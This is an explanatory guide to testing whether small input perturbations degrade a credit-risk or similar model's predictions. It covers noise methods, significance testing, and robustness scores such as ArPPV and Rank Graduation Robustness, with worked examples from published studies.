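# Testing whether input perturbations significantly degrade a model's predictions

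## What the test asks and what it needs

A credit-default model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to stop repaying, based on the lender's records of things like income, existing debts and past late payments. Some of those records are slightly wrong. Applicants round their incomes, clerks mistype them, and a salary entered in March may have changed by June. The lender will normally check the model on past records as they stand, errors included, but this doesn't show how well the model would predict if the records had more errors or different ones.

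In a perturbation test, an analyst takes past applicants whose outcomes the lender already knows, changes their incomes by small random amounts, runs the model again and compares its performance with that on the original incomes. Performance will nearly always change a little, so the lender wants to know whether it falls by more than chance would explain, and whether it falls by more than the lender can tolerate.

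Those questions can have different answers. Suppose a lender with 200,000 past applicants sees correct predictions fall from 90.0% to 89.8%. With that many applicants, the fall is very probably real but may well be too small to matter. Another lender has 150 past applicants and sees correct predictions fall from 90% to 86%. A four-point fall would matter to this lender, but it amounts to six fewer correct predictions, which could be due to chance.

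### The procedure

The whole test has five steps.

1. Fix the model and the test sample. Training is over, and nobody adjusts the model from here on. The test sample is a set of cases that the model's builders held out of training and whose true outcomes are known. The model's score on these cases, against the true outcomes, is its unperturbed performance.
2. Perturb. The analyst changes the explanatory variables of the test cases, meaning the inputs from which the model predicts (other names are features and covariates). Adding random noise to each income is one way. The true outcomes stay as they are. The analyst repeats this many times with fresh noise, which gives many altered copies of the same test sample.
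3. Score. The model predicts on every copy, and the analyst scores the predictions and averages the scores over the copies. The performance drop is the unperturbed performance minus the performance on the perturbed sample.
4. Resample. A computer reshuffles or redraws the test results thousands of times, to show how large a drop chance alone tends to produce.
5. Decide. A rule turns the results into pass, fail or undecided. It may compare the drop with a margin, the largest drop that the user will tolerate, or compare the average score with a threshold.

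The rule in the last step must be set before anyone sees a perturbed score. A lender that already knows its model lost 0.02 is likely to judge a tolerance of 0.03 reasonable because its model would pass.

### What the score measures

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Accuracy can mislead in lending because most people repay. If one applicant in ten defaults, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 90% accurate but useless. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff the lender chooses between good and bad risks.

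Analysts therefore often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here, someone who defaulted) above a randomly chosen negative one (someone who repaid). A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A perturbation can lower the AUC without changing accuracy, as an example with five past applicants shows. The model gave the two who defaulted risks of 0.40 and 0.15, and the three who repaid risks of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a changed income lowers the second defaulter's risk from 0.15 to 0.08, that defaulter falls below the repayer at 0.10, and the AUC drops to 4/6, or 0.67. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 0.25, the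 model is right about three of the five applicants both before and after the change, so its accuracy stays the same.

Real models lose far less than that from small errors. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, ran the perturbing and scoring steps at the American bank Wells Fargo, using public records of credit card customers in Taiwan. They compared a linear model, a neural network and a boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees. The boosted tree model had an AUC of 0.813 on the training cases and 0.778 on the held-out ones. Testers hold cases out because a flexible model fits quirks of its training data that do not recur, which makes its score on that data too high.

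The researchers then made 100 altered versions of every test case, mostly by adding noise of 5% of each numeric variable's standard deviation (a measure of how widely its values spread). The trees and the neural network lost more AUC than the linear model did. The trees still had the highest AUC of the three on the perturbed data, because they had started at 0.778 and the linear model at 0.745. A lender who looked only at the drops would have picked the linear model, which predicted less well than the trees with or without the noise.

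The test makes sense only if the model fits the data reasonably well to begin with. Levene and Harris (2026) make this point about neural networks in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. In the extreme case, if a model gives every applicant the same risk, its predictions cannot get worse when incomes change.

### Chance, p-values and resampling

Chance affects the result in two ways. Another random draw of the noise would have altered the incomes differently, and the lender could have held out different applicants for the test sample.

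A model's score can vary a lot depending on which cases are sampled. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, estimated this variation for a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 300 held-out cases from a well-known set of German loan records. Their accuracy measure, which equals the AUC when the outcome is yes or no, had a standard error of 0.029, so another 300 applicants from the same source would typically have moved the score by about 0.03 with no perturbation at all. The drop in score under perturbation is usually steadier than the score itself, because both scores use the same applicants and much of the sampling variation cancels. Random variation from the noise remains. Levene and Harris note that under small noise a network's error may fluctuate around its baseline, so a perturbed copy can even score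 better than the original.

To judge a drop in performance, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data might contradict. In the basic version, the null hypothesis is that the perturbation makes no difference to performance and any drop in the sample is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a drop at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value, conventionally below 0.05, counts as evidence that the drop is real.

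A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the model has a 3% chance of being robust. A large p-value does not show that the model is robust either, because a test with 150 applicants will often give a large p-value even when the loss is real. The p-value also does not show whether the loss is tolerable, so the procedure needs a margin as well.

Older statistical tests calculate the p-value from a formula, which usually relies on assumptions about how the errors are distributed. A trustworthy formula may be hard to find for an AUC averaged over a hundred noisy copies. Resampling instead estimates the p-value by repeated computation on the data. If the perturbation made no difference, it would not matter which of an applicant's two predictions was labelled perturbed and which unperturbed. So the computer swaps each applicant's two predictions with a 50% chance, recalculates the drop across all applicants,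 and repeats this 10,000 times. If 200 of those shuffles give a drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.02.

The bootstrap, a different kind of resampling, draws test cases with replacement, so some applicants appear more than once and others not at all. Each redrawn sample represents one the lender might have had, and the spread of scores across these samples estimates how much a score would vary from sample to sample. Sokolov and colleagues obtained their 0.029 this way, from 2,000 redraws.

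### Retraining, worst-case search and drift

Several other checks are also called robustness testing, so their results are easy to confuse.

Altering the training data and fitting the model again can be useful, but it gives the lender a new model. Levene and Harris contrast their work with that of earlier researchers, who added noise during training to get a better network. They add noise only when testing a network that no longer changes. Retraining can help the lender evaluate its way of building models, but it doesn't show how a wrong income will affect the predictions of the model already in use.

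In adversarial testing, the tester searches for the change to an input that does the most damage within some limit, as an attacker or a dishonest applicant might. Random noise will seldom produce that change, so a model can do well on average under random errors and still have a weak spot that a determined search would find. One of the summaries Prakash and colleagues use is the largest change in prediction among their 100 random versions. This comes somewhat closer to a worst case, but it covers only the changes that happened to be drawn.

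In drift detection, the lender compares new, unaltered applications with those used to build the model and looks for signs that the population has changed. Incomes may have risen generally, or defaults may have become more common. The relation between income and default may also have changed. In a recession, for example, people on middling incomes may start to default more often. The perturbation test cannot reproduce this last change by adding noise to old incomes, because it keeps the old outcomes. Prakash and colleagues consider each of these shifts a hard problem in its own right and do not expect any model to be robust to all of them.

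### Where the practice comes from

Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, defined robustness as a property of a procedure whose answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Box, a statistician, was thinking of methods for fitting models and of assumptions such as exactly normal errors. Correctly recorded inputs are another ideal assumption, so the definition extends fairly easily to input perturbations. The requirement that departures be of a kind that occurs in practice also applies, and it is the more demanding part of the definition. For example, noise unlike any error a lender makes is a poor test of a lending model.

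Banks came to perturbation testing through model validation, in which people who did not build a model check it. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called for sensitivity analysis where it suited the model in its guidance on model risk, OCC (2011). Banks were to make small changes to the inputs and check whether the outputs stayed within an expected range. Unexpectedly large changes in the outputs could indicate an unstable model. The guidance also suggested varying several inputs at once, since they may interact. It left banks to set the expected range, and it cautioned that statistical tests often cannot determine from a sample whether a hypothesis is true. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text in April 2026. It describes testing in more general terms, no longer names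 sensitivity analysis, and sets no enforceable standards.

The practice of scoring robustness and comparing the score with a threshold owes much to a group around the statistician Paolo Giudici at the University of Pavia. In *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Giudici proposes one measure each for security, accuracy, fairness and explainability, all based on the same comparison of rankings. The security measure, Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR), is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the ranking of a model's predictions after a perturbation matches the ranking before it. Sokolov and colleagues later put an uncertainty interval around a score that combines the accuracy, explainability and robustness measures. A model passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is undecided.

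RGR compares new predictions with old ones without using the true outcomes. It therefore measures prediction stability rather than performance, since a model can keep making the same wrong prediction after its inputs are perturbed. Both kinds of score are reported as robustness results, and the term "mean robustness score" has no single standard definition. *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024) takes the average AUC over ten perturbed copies of the test data, which measures performance. *Robustness Score Under Input Perturbation*, a function for the statistical language R, averages a measure of agreement with the original predictions and gives 1 when the noise leaves them unchanged. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) lists the relative drop in performance and the spread of scores across perturbations as further options. The main score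 of Prakash and colleagues rises as predictions become less stable. It has no upper limit, so they recommend it for comparing models rather than for judging one alone.

The choice of score can determine whether a model passes the test. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results for a model of bank employees' salary growth after the top 5% and bottom 5% of values in every input were swapped. RGR, which compares the ranking of the predictions, was 0.76, while a score that compares the predicted values themselves was 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the model passes only on RGR.

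## Choosing how and how much to perturb the inputs

The analyst has to decide how to change each variable and by how much. Incomes, counts of late payments and types of employment need different methods, and some methods produce applicants who could not exist.

### Adding noise to numeric variables

The usual method is to add a random amount to each value. For every variable of every test case, the computer draws a number ε from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and calculates

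new value = old value + b × σ × ε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the variable across the data, and b is the perturbation strength, which Prakash and colleagues call the budget. At b = 0.05, the noise's standard deviation is 5% of the variable's. Scaling by σ lets the analyst use the same b for incomes in the tens of thousands and for ratios between 0 and 1.

Take an applicant aged 37 who earns 40,000 a year, owes 12,000 and has made one late payment. One set of draws at 5% strength might look like this:

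| Variable | Old value | σ | b × σ | ε | Noise | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 | +800 | 40,800 |
| Debt | 12,000 | 8,000 | 400 | −1.2 | −480 | 11,520 |
| Age | 37 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 37.3 |
| Late payments | 1 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 1.4 | +0.105 | 1.105 |

The model predicts this applicant's risk from the last column. In the next copy of the test sample, the same applicant gets four new draws.

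The draws in the table are independent, so income can rise while debt falls. This is reasonable if each error is a separate clerical mistake, but it works less well for strongly correlated variables. For example, the Taiwanese credit card records include six monthly bills, and one customer's bills for two neighboring months were 19,549 and 19,920. Independent noise will often raise one and lower the other, producing a billing history unlike most in the data.

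To avoid this, Prakash and colleagues draw the noise for all numeric variables jointly, with the same correlations as the data. For two variables with correlation r, the computer can draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, and set

ε₁ = z₁

ε₂ = r × z₁ + √(1 − r²) × z₂

If r is 0.9, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, then ε₂ is 0.68 and both bills rise. With independent noise, ε₂ would be −0.5 and the second bill would fall. With more variables, the same calculation uses a matrix.

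Correlated noise moved the predictions on these records more than independent noise did. At 5% strength, the average prediction volatility (the typical size of the change in a prediction) was 12% to 17% higher with correlated noise, depending on the model. Prakash and colleagues explain that the models spread their reliance over the six bills, so the effects add up when all six rise together and partly cancel when they move separately.

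Correlated noise keeps the inputs plausible, but it doesn't necessarily resemble real errors. People with high incomes may also have large debts, but a clerk who mistypes an income has no reason to mistype the debt in the same direction. A currency conversion error, however, would affect all six bills at once. The analyst needs to know how the errors arise before choosing between correlated and independent noise.

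The same researchers also propose adaptive noise, which is smaller where the data are dense. They divide a variable's values into bins by rank, calculate the standard deviation within each bin and smooth it across neighboring bins. They then replace σ in the noise formula by

local scale = s × σ / min(s_max, σ)

where s is the smoothed spread in the case's own bin and s_max is the largest such spread. Suppose that σ for income is 20,000 and s_max, among the top earners, is 30,000. The smaller of the two is σ, so the local scale is simply s. An applicant in a crowded part of the range where s is 1,500 gets noise with a standard deviation of 75 at 5% strength, while a top earner gets 1,500.

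On the Taiwanese records, with both kinds of noise at 5%, adaptive noise moved the predictions of all three models less than a third as far as ordinary correlated noise did. Readers therefore learn little from the strength of the noise unless they also know the method. Adaptive noise keeps each altered case close to real ones, but applicants don't make smaller mistakes just because their incomes are common. A lender whose applicants often misstate their pay by 1,000 would get too favorable a result from adaptive noise.

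Another way to allow for uneven data is to perturb ranks, as described in PiML's *Robustness*, part of the guide to a Python toolbox for building and checking models. The method converts each value to its quantile, which is its position in the sorted data on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adds a uniform random number between −b/2 and b/2 and converts the result back to the nearest available value. This suits skewed variables and only produces values found in the data.

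The guide's own example also shows that a small change in rank can greatly change the input when the data have a gap. The data are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50, and the case has a value of 3 at quantile 0.7. Adding noise of 0.12 gives 0.82, which rounds to 0.8, where the value is 40, about 13 times the original.

### Counts and categories

Prakash and colleagues round discrete variables to the nearest whole number after adding the noise, so that a model isn't penalized for its behavior at values that never occur, such as 1.105 late payments. Rounding returns the applicant in the table to age 37 and one late payment.

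Rounding to whole numbers cancels any noise smaller than 0.5. At 5% strength, about 40% of draws would still change the applicant's age, but changing the number of late payments would take a draw more than 6.7 standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens. A lender could test thousands of perturbed copies without changing the payment history in any of them, even though the model often relies on it most. In the Taiwanese data, the latest payment status was among the three most important inputs to both the linear model and the boosted trees. The researchers avoided this problem by raising the noise scale for discrete variables.

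Categorical inputs such as type of employment have no natural distance between their values. The simplest way to perturb them is shuffling, which replaces a category with one drawn at random according to how common each one is. PiML does this to a chosen share of the cases. If categories A, B and C make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data and the chosen share is 30%, only about 20% of cases change, because the draw often returns the original category.

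Shuffling is as likely to make a drastic change as a slight one if the two new categories are equally common. Prakash and colleagues suggest a "pseudo-distance" that favors slight changes:

1. Calculate the average outcome in each category. In the Taiwanese data, 19.7% of customers with a graduate degree defaulted, 23.5% of those with a university education, 25.6% of those with high school and 7.7% of the rest.
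2. Take the difference between each pair of categories and divide by the largest difference for that variable. University is then 0.12 from high school, 0.21 from graduate school and 0.88 from "others".
3. For each combination of categories in the training data, add up its distances from the test case over all p categorical variables.
4. Keep the combinations whose total distance is at most b × p.
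5. Draw one of these at random, and accept it with a probability set in advance. Otherwise leave the case as it was.

The method only produces new combinations that occur in the training data, so it will not turn a working Monday into a working Sunday unless the data include a working Sunday. Its distances are cruder, because two groups can default equally often for quite different reasons. The researchers accept that expert judgment may give a better measure of closeness.

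The rescaling in step 2 also has odd effects. Default rates hardly differ by marital status, so the 2.3-point gap between married and single customers becomes a distance of 0.97. The 2.1-point gap between university and high school becomes only 0.12. The study perturbed sex, education and marital status together at a strength of 0.2, which allows a total distance of 0.6. No married customer can therefore become single, and no customer's recorded sex can change, because its two categories are a distance of 1 apart.

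Prakash and colleagues advise caution about perturbing categorical inputs. Changing a record's season from winter to summer without changing its temperature, for example, is not a small change.

### Swapping the tails

The tail swap in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* is a much harsher perturbation. With 1,000 applicants and a 5% swap, the analyst sorts the incomes and exchanges the 50 highest with the 50 lowest. One way to pair them is to give the highest earner the lowest income, the second-highest earner the second-lowest, and so on. An applicant who earns 9,000 might then appear to earn 400,000. The other 900 incomes stay unchanged.

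The analyst repeats the swap for every input. If there are ten inputs and the people with extreme values on one are unrelated to those with extreme values on another, about 65% of applicants get at least one value from the opposite end of the range. The University of Pavia group intends its robustness measures to cover extreme events and cyberattacks, and the swap is closer to those than to rounded incomes. A poor score after a tail swap is therefore weak evidence about how well the model predicts when its inputs contain ordinary errors.

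### Impossible inputs

Normal noise is unbounded, so it can produce invalid values. If an applicant earns 500 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000, the perturbed income will be negative about 31% of the time. *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* reports the same problem with a count of recent credit inquiries, which became negative for some cases.

The standard remedy is clipping, which moves any out-of-range value to the nearest limit. Prakash and colleagues use the smallest and largest values in the original data as the limits. Clipping makes the noise lopsided near a limit, because noise can only increase the debt of an applicant who has none. It also piles up cases at exactly zero debt. If a tree model has learned that applicants with no debt are unusual, this pile-up changes its predictions for reasons unrelated to the errors under study. Counting the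 values that clipping moved shows the size of the pile-up.

Clipping each variable separately does not prevent impossible combinations. For example, an applicant aged 19 cannot have spent 15 years in the same job, though each value is ordinary on its own. A tail swap produces many such records, even though every value in it is real. Correlated noise makes them rarer, but it follows only the average, roughly straight-line relation between variables, so it cannot guarantee that service is shorter than age. The analyst has to check such rules separately and redraw the cases that break them. If the model uses the ratio of debt to income, the analyst should recalculate it from the perturbed debt and income, because adding noise to the ratio as well would make it inconsistent with them.

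At low strengths, most choices about how to perturb the inputs matter little. Prakash and colleagues compared the correlations in the data before and after perturbation and found almost no difference when the perturbation was weak. As its strength increased, independent noise distorted the correlations faster than correlated noise did.

### When the method changes the verdict

*Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* compares three boosted tree models on simulated credit data with 21 inputs. The simplest had 100 trees with a single split each and an AUC of 0.767 on the test data. A slightly deeper model, with 100 trees of depth two, reached 0.772. The most complex had 300 trees of depth five and was badly overfitted, with an AUC of 0.979 on the training data and 0.744 on the test data.

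The researchers perturbed the test data with correlated normal noise, with quantile noise and with a model-based method of their own. The model-based method compresses the inputs into a few underlying components, adds noise to the components and rebuilds the inputs from them. Rebuilding is imperfect even without noise, so the method adds only the difference that the noise makes:

new value = old value + (value rebuilt with noise − value rebuilt without noise)

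The two simpler models had about the same average AUC under normal noise. Under quantile noise and model-based noise, the depth-two model fell behind the single-split model as the strength increased. The researchers concluded that the single-split model might be the better choice, since its AUC on the unperturbed data was only 0.005 lower. Someone who had tried only normal noise would have had little reason to accept the lower AUC. The overfitted model did worst at every strength, so the choice of perturbation method mattered only for comparing the two simpler models.

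It is hard to say which method was right, because the data were simulated and there were no real recording errors to compare the noise with. The researchers also point out that the same nominal strength produces different amounts of change under different methods. The depth-two model may have fallen behind partly because it faced larger changes.

### Setting the strength

Many analysts start from a round number. By default, the R function *Robustness Score Under Input Perturbation* adds noise equal to 5% of each variable's standard deviation. The model-based study recommends strengths between 1% and 10%. These are conventions that nobody derived from the errors in a particular lender's files.

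The same perturbation strength can mean different things in different software. safeai, a Python package that calculates RGR, uses the strength as the standard deviation of the noise, without scaling it to the variable. A strength of 0.05 therefore changes an income by a few cents but a ratio between 0 and 1 by a noticeable amount. The two conventions agree only if the user first rescales every variable to a standard deviation of 1.

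It is best to base the strength of the perturbation on measured error. Hinestrosa, Sears and colleagues (2023) did this in *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier* for a cancer test that uses seven proteins in the blood. For each protein, they calculated how much readings varied within a patient, as a percentage of the patient's average, then averaged this over all patients. They altered 68% of the readings by up to this percentage and the other 32% by one to two times this percentage. For a protein that varies by 10%, a reading of 200 would usually stay between 180 and 220 and never go outside 160 to 240.

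The AUC averaged 0.967 across 100 perturbed copies of the readings, against 0.971 for the originals, and never fell below 0.962. The share of people without cancer whom the test correctly cleared fell from 91.0% to 89.4%, which means 16 more false alarms for every 1,000 such people tested. The researchers ran this check on the patients they had used to train the model, so the scores themselves are probably too high. They also left out errors of more than twice the typical size, which make up about 5% of cases under a normal distribution.

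Recorded data already contain errors, and perturbing the data adds more. If the added noise is as large as the existing error and independent of it, the total error has a standard deviation about 1.4 times the original. The test therefore shows how worse measurement would affect the model's predictions.

Data-entry errors have a different pattern, since most entries are exactly right and a few are badly wrong. Suppose a lender checks 500 applications against payslips and finds 15 wrong incomes. It could then alter 3% of the incomes in each copy of the data, using errors like the ones it found, such as a missing zero. Adding 5% noise to everyone's income would instead test how the model handles small errors in every entry.

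Chuah, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers*, used a similar method, which they call replacement noise, to imitate faulty readings from laboratory equipment. They built six classifiers that used blood samples from 159 children to identify which children had an autism diagnosis. In each variable, they replaced a share of the values with random draws from a normal distribution with that variable's mean and standard deviation. They raised the share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and made 1,000 corrupted datasets at each step.

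All six classifiers lost about four percentage points of accuracy for every 10% of values replaced, and ended near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The decline was close to a straight line, so it gives a rough estimate of how many wrong values are acceptable. A classifier that starts at 93.8% would fall to 80%, a common minimum for clinical use, when about a third of the values are wrong.

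Normally distributed noise did much less harm in the same study, even when its standard deviation equaled the variable's own. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4% for one of the linear classifiers and fell from 91.7% to 84.7% for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. However, Chuah and colleagues also added noise to the training data and refitted the classifiers each time, so the classifiers could adapt to it. A model trained without such noise might well lose more accuracy.

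Sensors can fail in ways that no amount of normal noise will imitate. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, built a test with eight faults for models that forecast from sensor readings:

| Fault | Change to the recent readings | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds an offset | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks the signal | To a quarter of its size |
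| Noise | Adds normal noise | 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | Distorts one reading per sensor | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Slows part of the record | Factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Speeds up part of the record, then repeats the last value | Factor of 0.1 |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats an old reading | Nearly the whole record |
| Missing data | Removes readings from all sensors | About half the record |

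For each test case, the benchmark draws a severity at random between zero and the strongest setting. For every fault except missing data, a higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of the eligible ones. The researchers took the types of fault from studies of real equipment and used reported faults to help set some of the limits. They chose the final values mainly to make results comparable across datasets, and they tell users to check a model against faults recorded in their own system before relying on it.

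The models with the lowest error on clean data were often not the best once sensors failed. On data from a wind turbine, two models slightly outperformed a recurrent neural network (one that reads the record step by step) on clean readings, but the recurrent network had the lowest error of all when each model was tested on the fault that degraded its predictions most.

The most damaging fault also varied with the task. Noise and other distortions of the values usually did the most damage on the air quality and wind turbine data, while stuck or missing readings usually did the most on the electricity transformer and road traffic data. When Windmann and colleagues had the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature instead of all seven readings, distorted values became the worst problem for all seven models at the original forecast length. A tester who tried only normal noise would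 have missed the main weakness of many models on the transformer and traffic data.

### When a perturbation is too large

A good model should change its prediction when its inputs change a lot. If an applicant's recorded income falls from 40,000 to 4,000, the estimated risk should rise. Prakash and colleagues therefore keep their perturbation budgets small, and note that a model whose predictions don't change under large perturbations may have failed to learn from its inputs.

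A large change can also make the recorded outcome wrong. Keeping the old outcomes assumes that the perturbation would not have changed them, as PiML notes. If the perturbation represents a typing error, the assumption holds however large the error is, because the applicant's real income never changed. But if it represents a real loss of income, an applicant who repaid on 40,000 might have defaulted on 4,000. If the model predicted that default, scoring it against the old outcome would count a correct prediction as a mistake. The analyst should decide which case the perturbation represents, and keep it small if it represents a real change.

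Even within the reasonable range, the models' ranking can change as the perturbations get stronger. Levene and Harris fit a curve to each network's error at increasing noise levels and compare the whole curves. Their index is 1 if one curve lies below another throughout, 0 if it lies above throughout, and in between if the curves cross. On the Taiwanese records, the linear model and the boosted trees were both fairly stable when small perturbations affected all the variables, but the trees became the more stable of the two as the perturbations grew. Testing at several strengths reveals such crossings, but the lender still has to choose in advance which strength to base the decision on.

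## Scoring each perturbed sample and averaging the scores

For each past applicant, the lender now has a true outcome, an original prediction and perhaps 100 perturbed predictions. The lender can measure performance by comparing the perturbed predictions with the true outcome, and prediction stability by comparing them with the original prediction.

In the formulas below, yᵢ is the true outcome for applicant i, ŷᵢ is the original prediction, and ŷᵢₖ is the prediction for the same applicant on copy k. There are n applicants and K copies.

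### Scores that use the true outcomes

The performance drop on perturbed copy k is S₀ − Sₖ, where S₀ is the model's performance on the unperturbed data and Sₖ is its performance on that copy. If the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.76, the drop is 0.02. For measures where lower is better, such as squared error, the drop is Sₖ − S₀, so that a positive number still means worse performance.

The retained share of performance is Sₖ / S₀, here 0.76 / 0.78, or 97%. This overstates how much performance the model keeps, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A model that could no longer rank applicants at all would still retain 64%. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores first gives 0.26 / 0.28, or 93%, and a model reduced to guessing would then retain 0%.

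Some researchers instead report the share of the score that is lost, 1 − Sₖ / S₀. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* prints the fraction in this formula inverted, as S₀ / Sₖ. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 then gives −33% instead of 25%, although the text treats higher values as greater sensitivity.

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many predictions change. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. Perturbing their records makes 30 of the correct predictions wrong and 25 of the wrong ones correct. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but 55 people would get a different decision because of an error in their records.

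Squared error is less prone to this. Prakash and colleagues split the error on a perturbed case into the model's original error and the change in its prediction. Squaring the sum and averaging over the copies gives

average of (ŷᵢₖ − yᵢ)² = (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + average of (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² + 2 × (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) × average of (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)

The last term is zero if the perturbed predictions scatter evenly around the original one. For example, suppose the model gave a risk of 0.30 to an applicant who repaid (outcome 0), for a squared error of 0.09. Two perturbed copies give risks of 0.40 and 0.20, with squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The increase of 0.01 equals the average squared change in the prediction. Increases and decreases in error can still cancel if the noise moves predictions mostly in one direction. If the model overestimates risk and the noise tends to lower its predictions, squared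 error may even fall.

### Stable predictions from a poor model

Prediction-stability scores don't need outcomes, so a lender can calculate them for last month's applicants, who haven't had time to default. But a useless model can get a perfect score by predicting the same risk for every applicant. The documentation of *Robustness Score Under Input Perturbation* includes such a model as an example and describes it as "perfectly robust". The function returns 1 for it without adding any noise.

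The safeai package treats this case differently. RGR is undefined when all the original predictions are equal, because its formula then divides by zero. When safeai draws a curve of RGR scores, it records undefined values as 0. The same model can therefore get the best possible score from one package and the worst from another.

A model can also be consistently wrong in a more damaging way, by assigning the lowest predicted risks to the people most likely to default. Its predictions may be just as steady as a good model's, so a stability score is informative only alongside the model's performance on unperturbed data.

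### Average prediction volatility

The main score of Prakash and colleagues is the average root perturbed prediction volatility (ArPPV). They first calculate a typical change for each applicant, then average over applicants:

rPPVᵢ = √( Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² / K )

ArPPV = Σᵢ rPPVᵢ / n

Suppose the model originally gives applicants A and B a risk of 0.20 each. On four perturbed copies, A gets 0.22, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.21, while B gets 0.20, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.20. The volatility is 0.019 for A and 0.080 for B, so the ArPPV for the two is 0.049. The average absolute change would be 0.015 for A and 0.040 for B. Squaring the changes gives more weight to occasional jumps like B's, which are common in tree models because their predictions change in steps.

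On the Taiwanese credit card records, with 5% noise in the numeric variables only, the three models compared as follows:

| Model | AUC on test cases | ArPPV, correlated noise | ArPPV, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |

The better a model ranked the customers, the more its predictions changed under perturbation. When only the categorical variables were perturbed, the boosted trees were instead the most stable and the neural network the least, because the network relied more on sex, education and marital status. Overall, Prakash and colleagues preferred the trees, which had the highest AUC and which they judged to be not much less stable than the other models.

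The unit of these figures is unclear. The researchers say that for yes-or-no outcomes the prediction is a probability, but 5% noise is unlikely to change the average probability by 0.42. The predictions were probably log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. That would also fit the researchers' remark that ArPPV has no upper limit, since a change in probability can't exceed 1.

ArPPV also favors models whose predictions stay close to the average. Moving every prediction halfway toward the average would halve any model's ArPPV without changing its ranking of applicants or its AUC. The linear model's low volatility may partly reflect a weaker response to relevant information. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that instability is generally difficult to tell from justified sensitivity. If default becomes much more likely above a certain level of debt, a good model's predictions should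 change sharply there.

### Rank Graduation Robustness

RGR avoids the problem of scale by using the order of the perturbed predictions and ignoring their size. The insurance company AXA distributes software for the measure and traces it to a 2024 paper by Babaei, Giudici and Raffinetti.

The calculation always adds up the original predictions, but in different orders. Adding them from lowest to highest gives the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. Adding them from highest to lowest gives the dual Lorenz curve. Adding them in the order of the perturbed predictions gives the concordance curve, which lies between the other two. Then

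RGR = 1 − (area between the concordance curve and the Lorenz curve) / (area between the dual Lorenz curve and the Lorenz curve)

For example, four applicants might have original risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows the running totals for the original order, its reverse and two possible perturbations. The last column gives the sum of each row's differences from the top row, and these sums are proportional to the areas.

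| Order of adding | One applicant | Two | Three | Four | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Highest to lowest | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle two swapped | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Lowest and highest swapped | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If the perturbation swaps the middle two applicants, RGR is 1 − 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.9. If it swaps the lowest and the highest, RGR is 1 − 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.1. Both perturbations swap one pair, but the score falls further when the swapped applicants' original risks were far apart.

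*On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025) proves that RGR is 1 only if the order is unchanged and 0 only if it is completely reversed. It also shows that reversing the perturbed order turns any score into 1 minus that score. Since a random order is as likely as its reverse, a random new ranking, unrelated to the old one, scores 0.5 on average, which makes 0.5 a very lenient threshold.

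Any change that keeps the predictions in the same order leaves RGR at 1. For example, if an error halves all four risks, to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, RGR is still 1. A lender that accepts the safest half of its applicants would make the same decisions. But a lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 0.25 would refuse two of the four applicants before the error and none after it.

The formula also works only for predictions that are not negative. Probabilities are never negative, but this restriction rules out some uses, such as predicting profits and losses.

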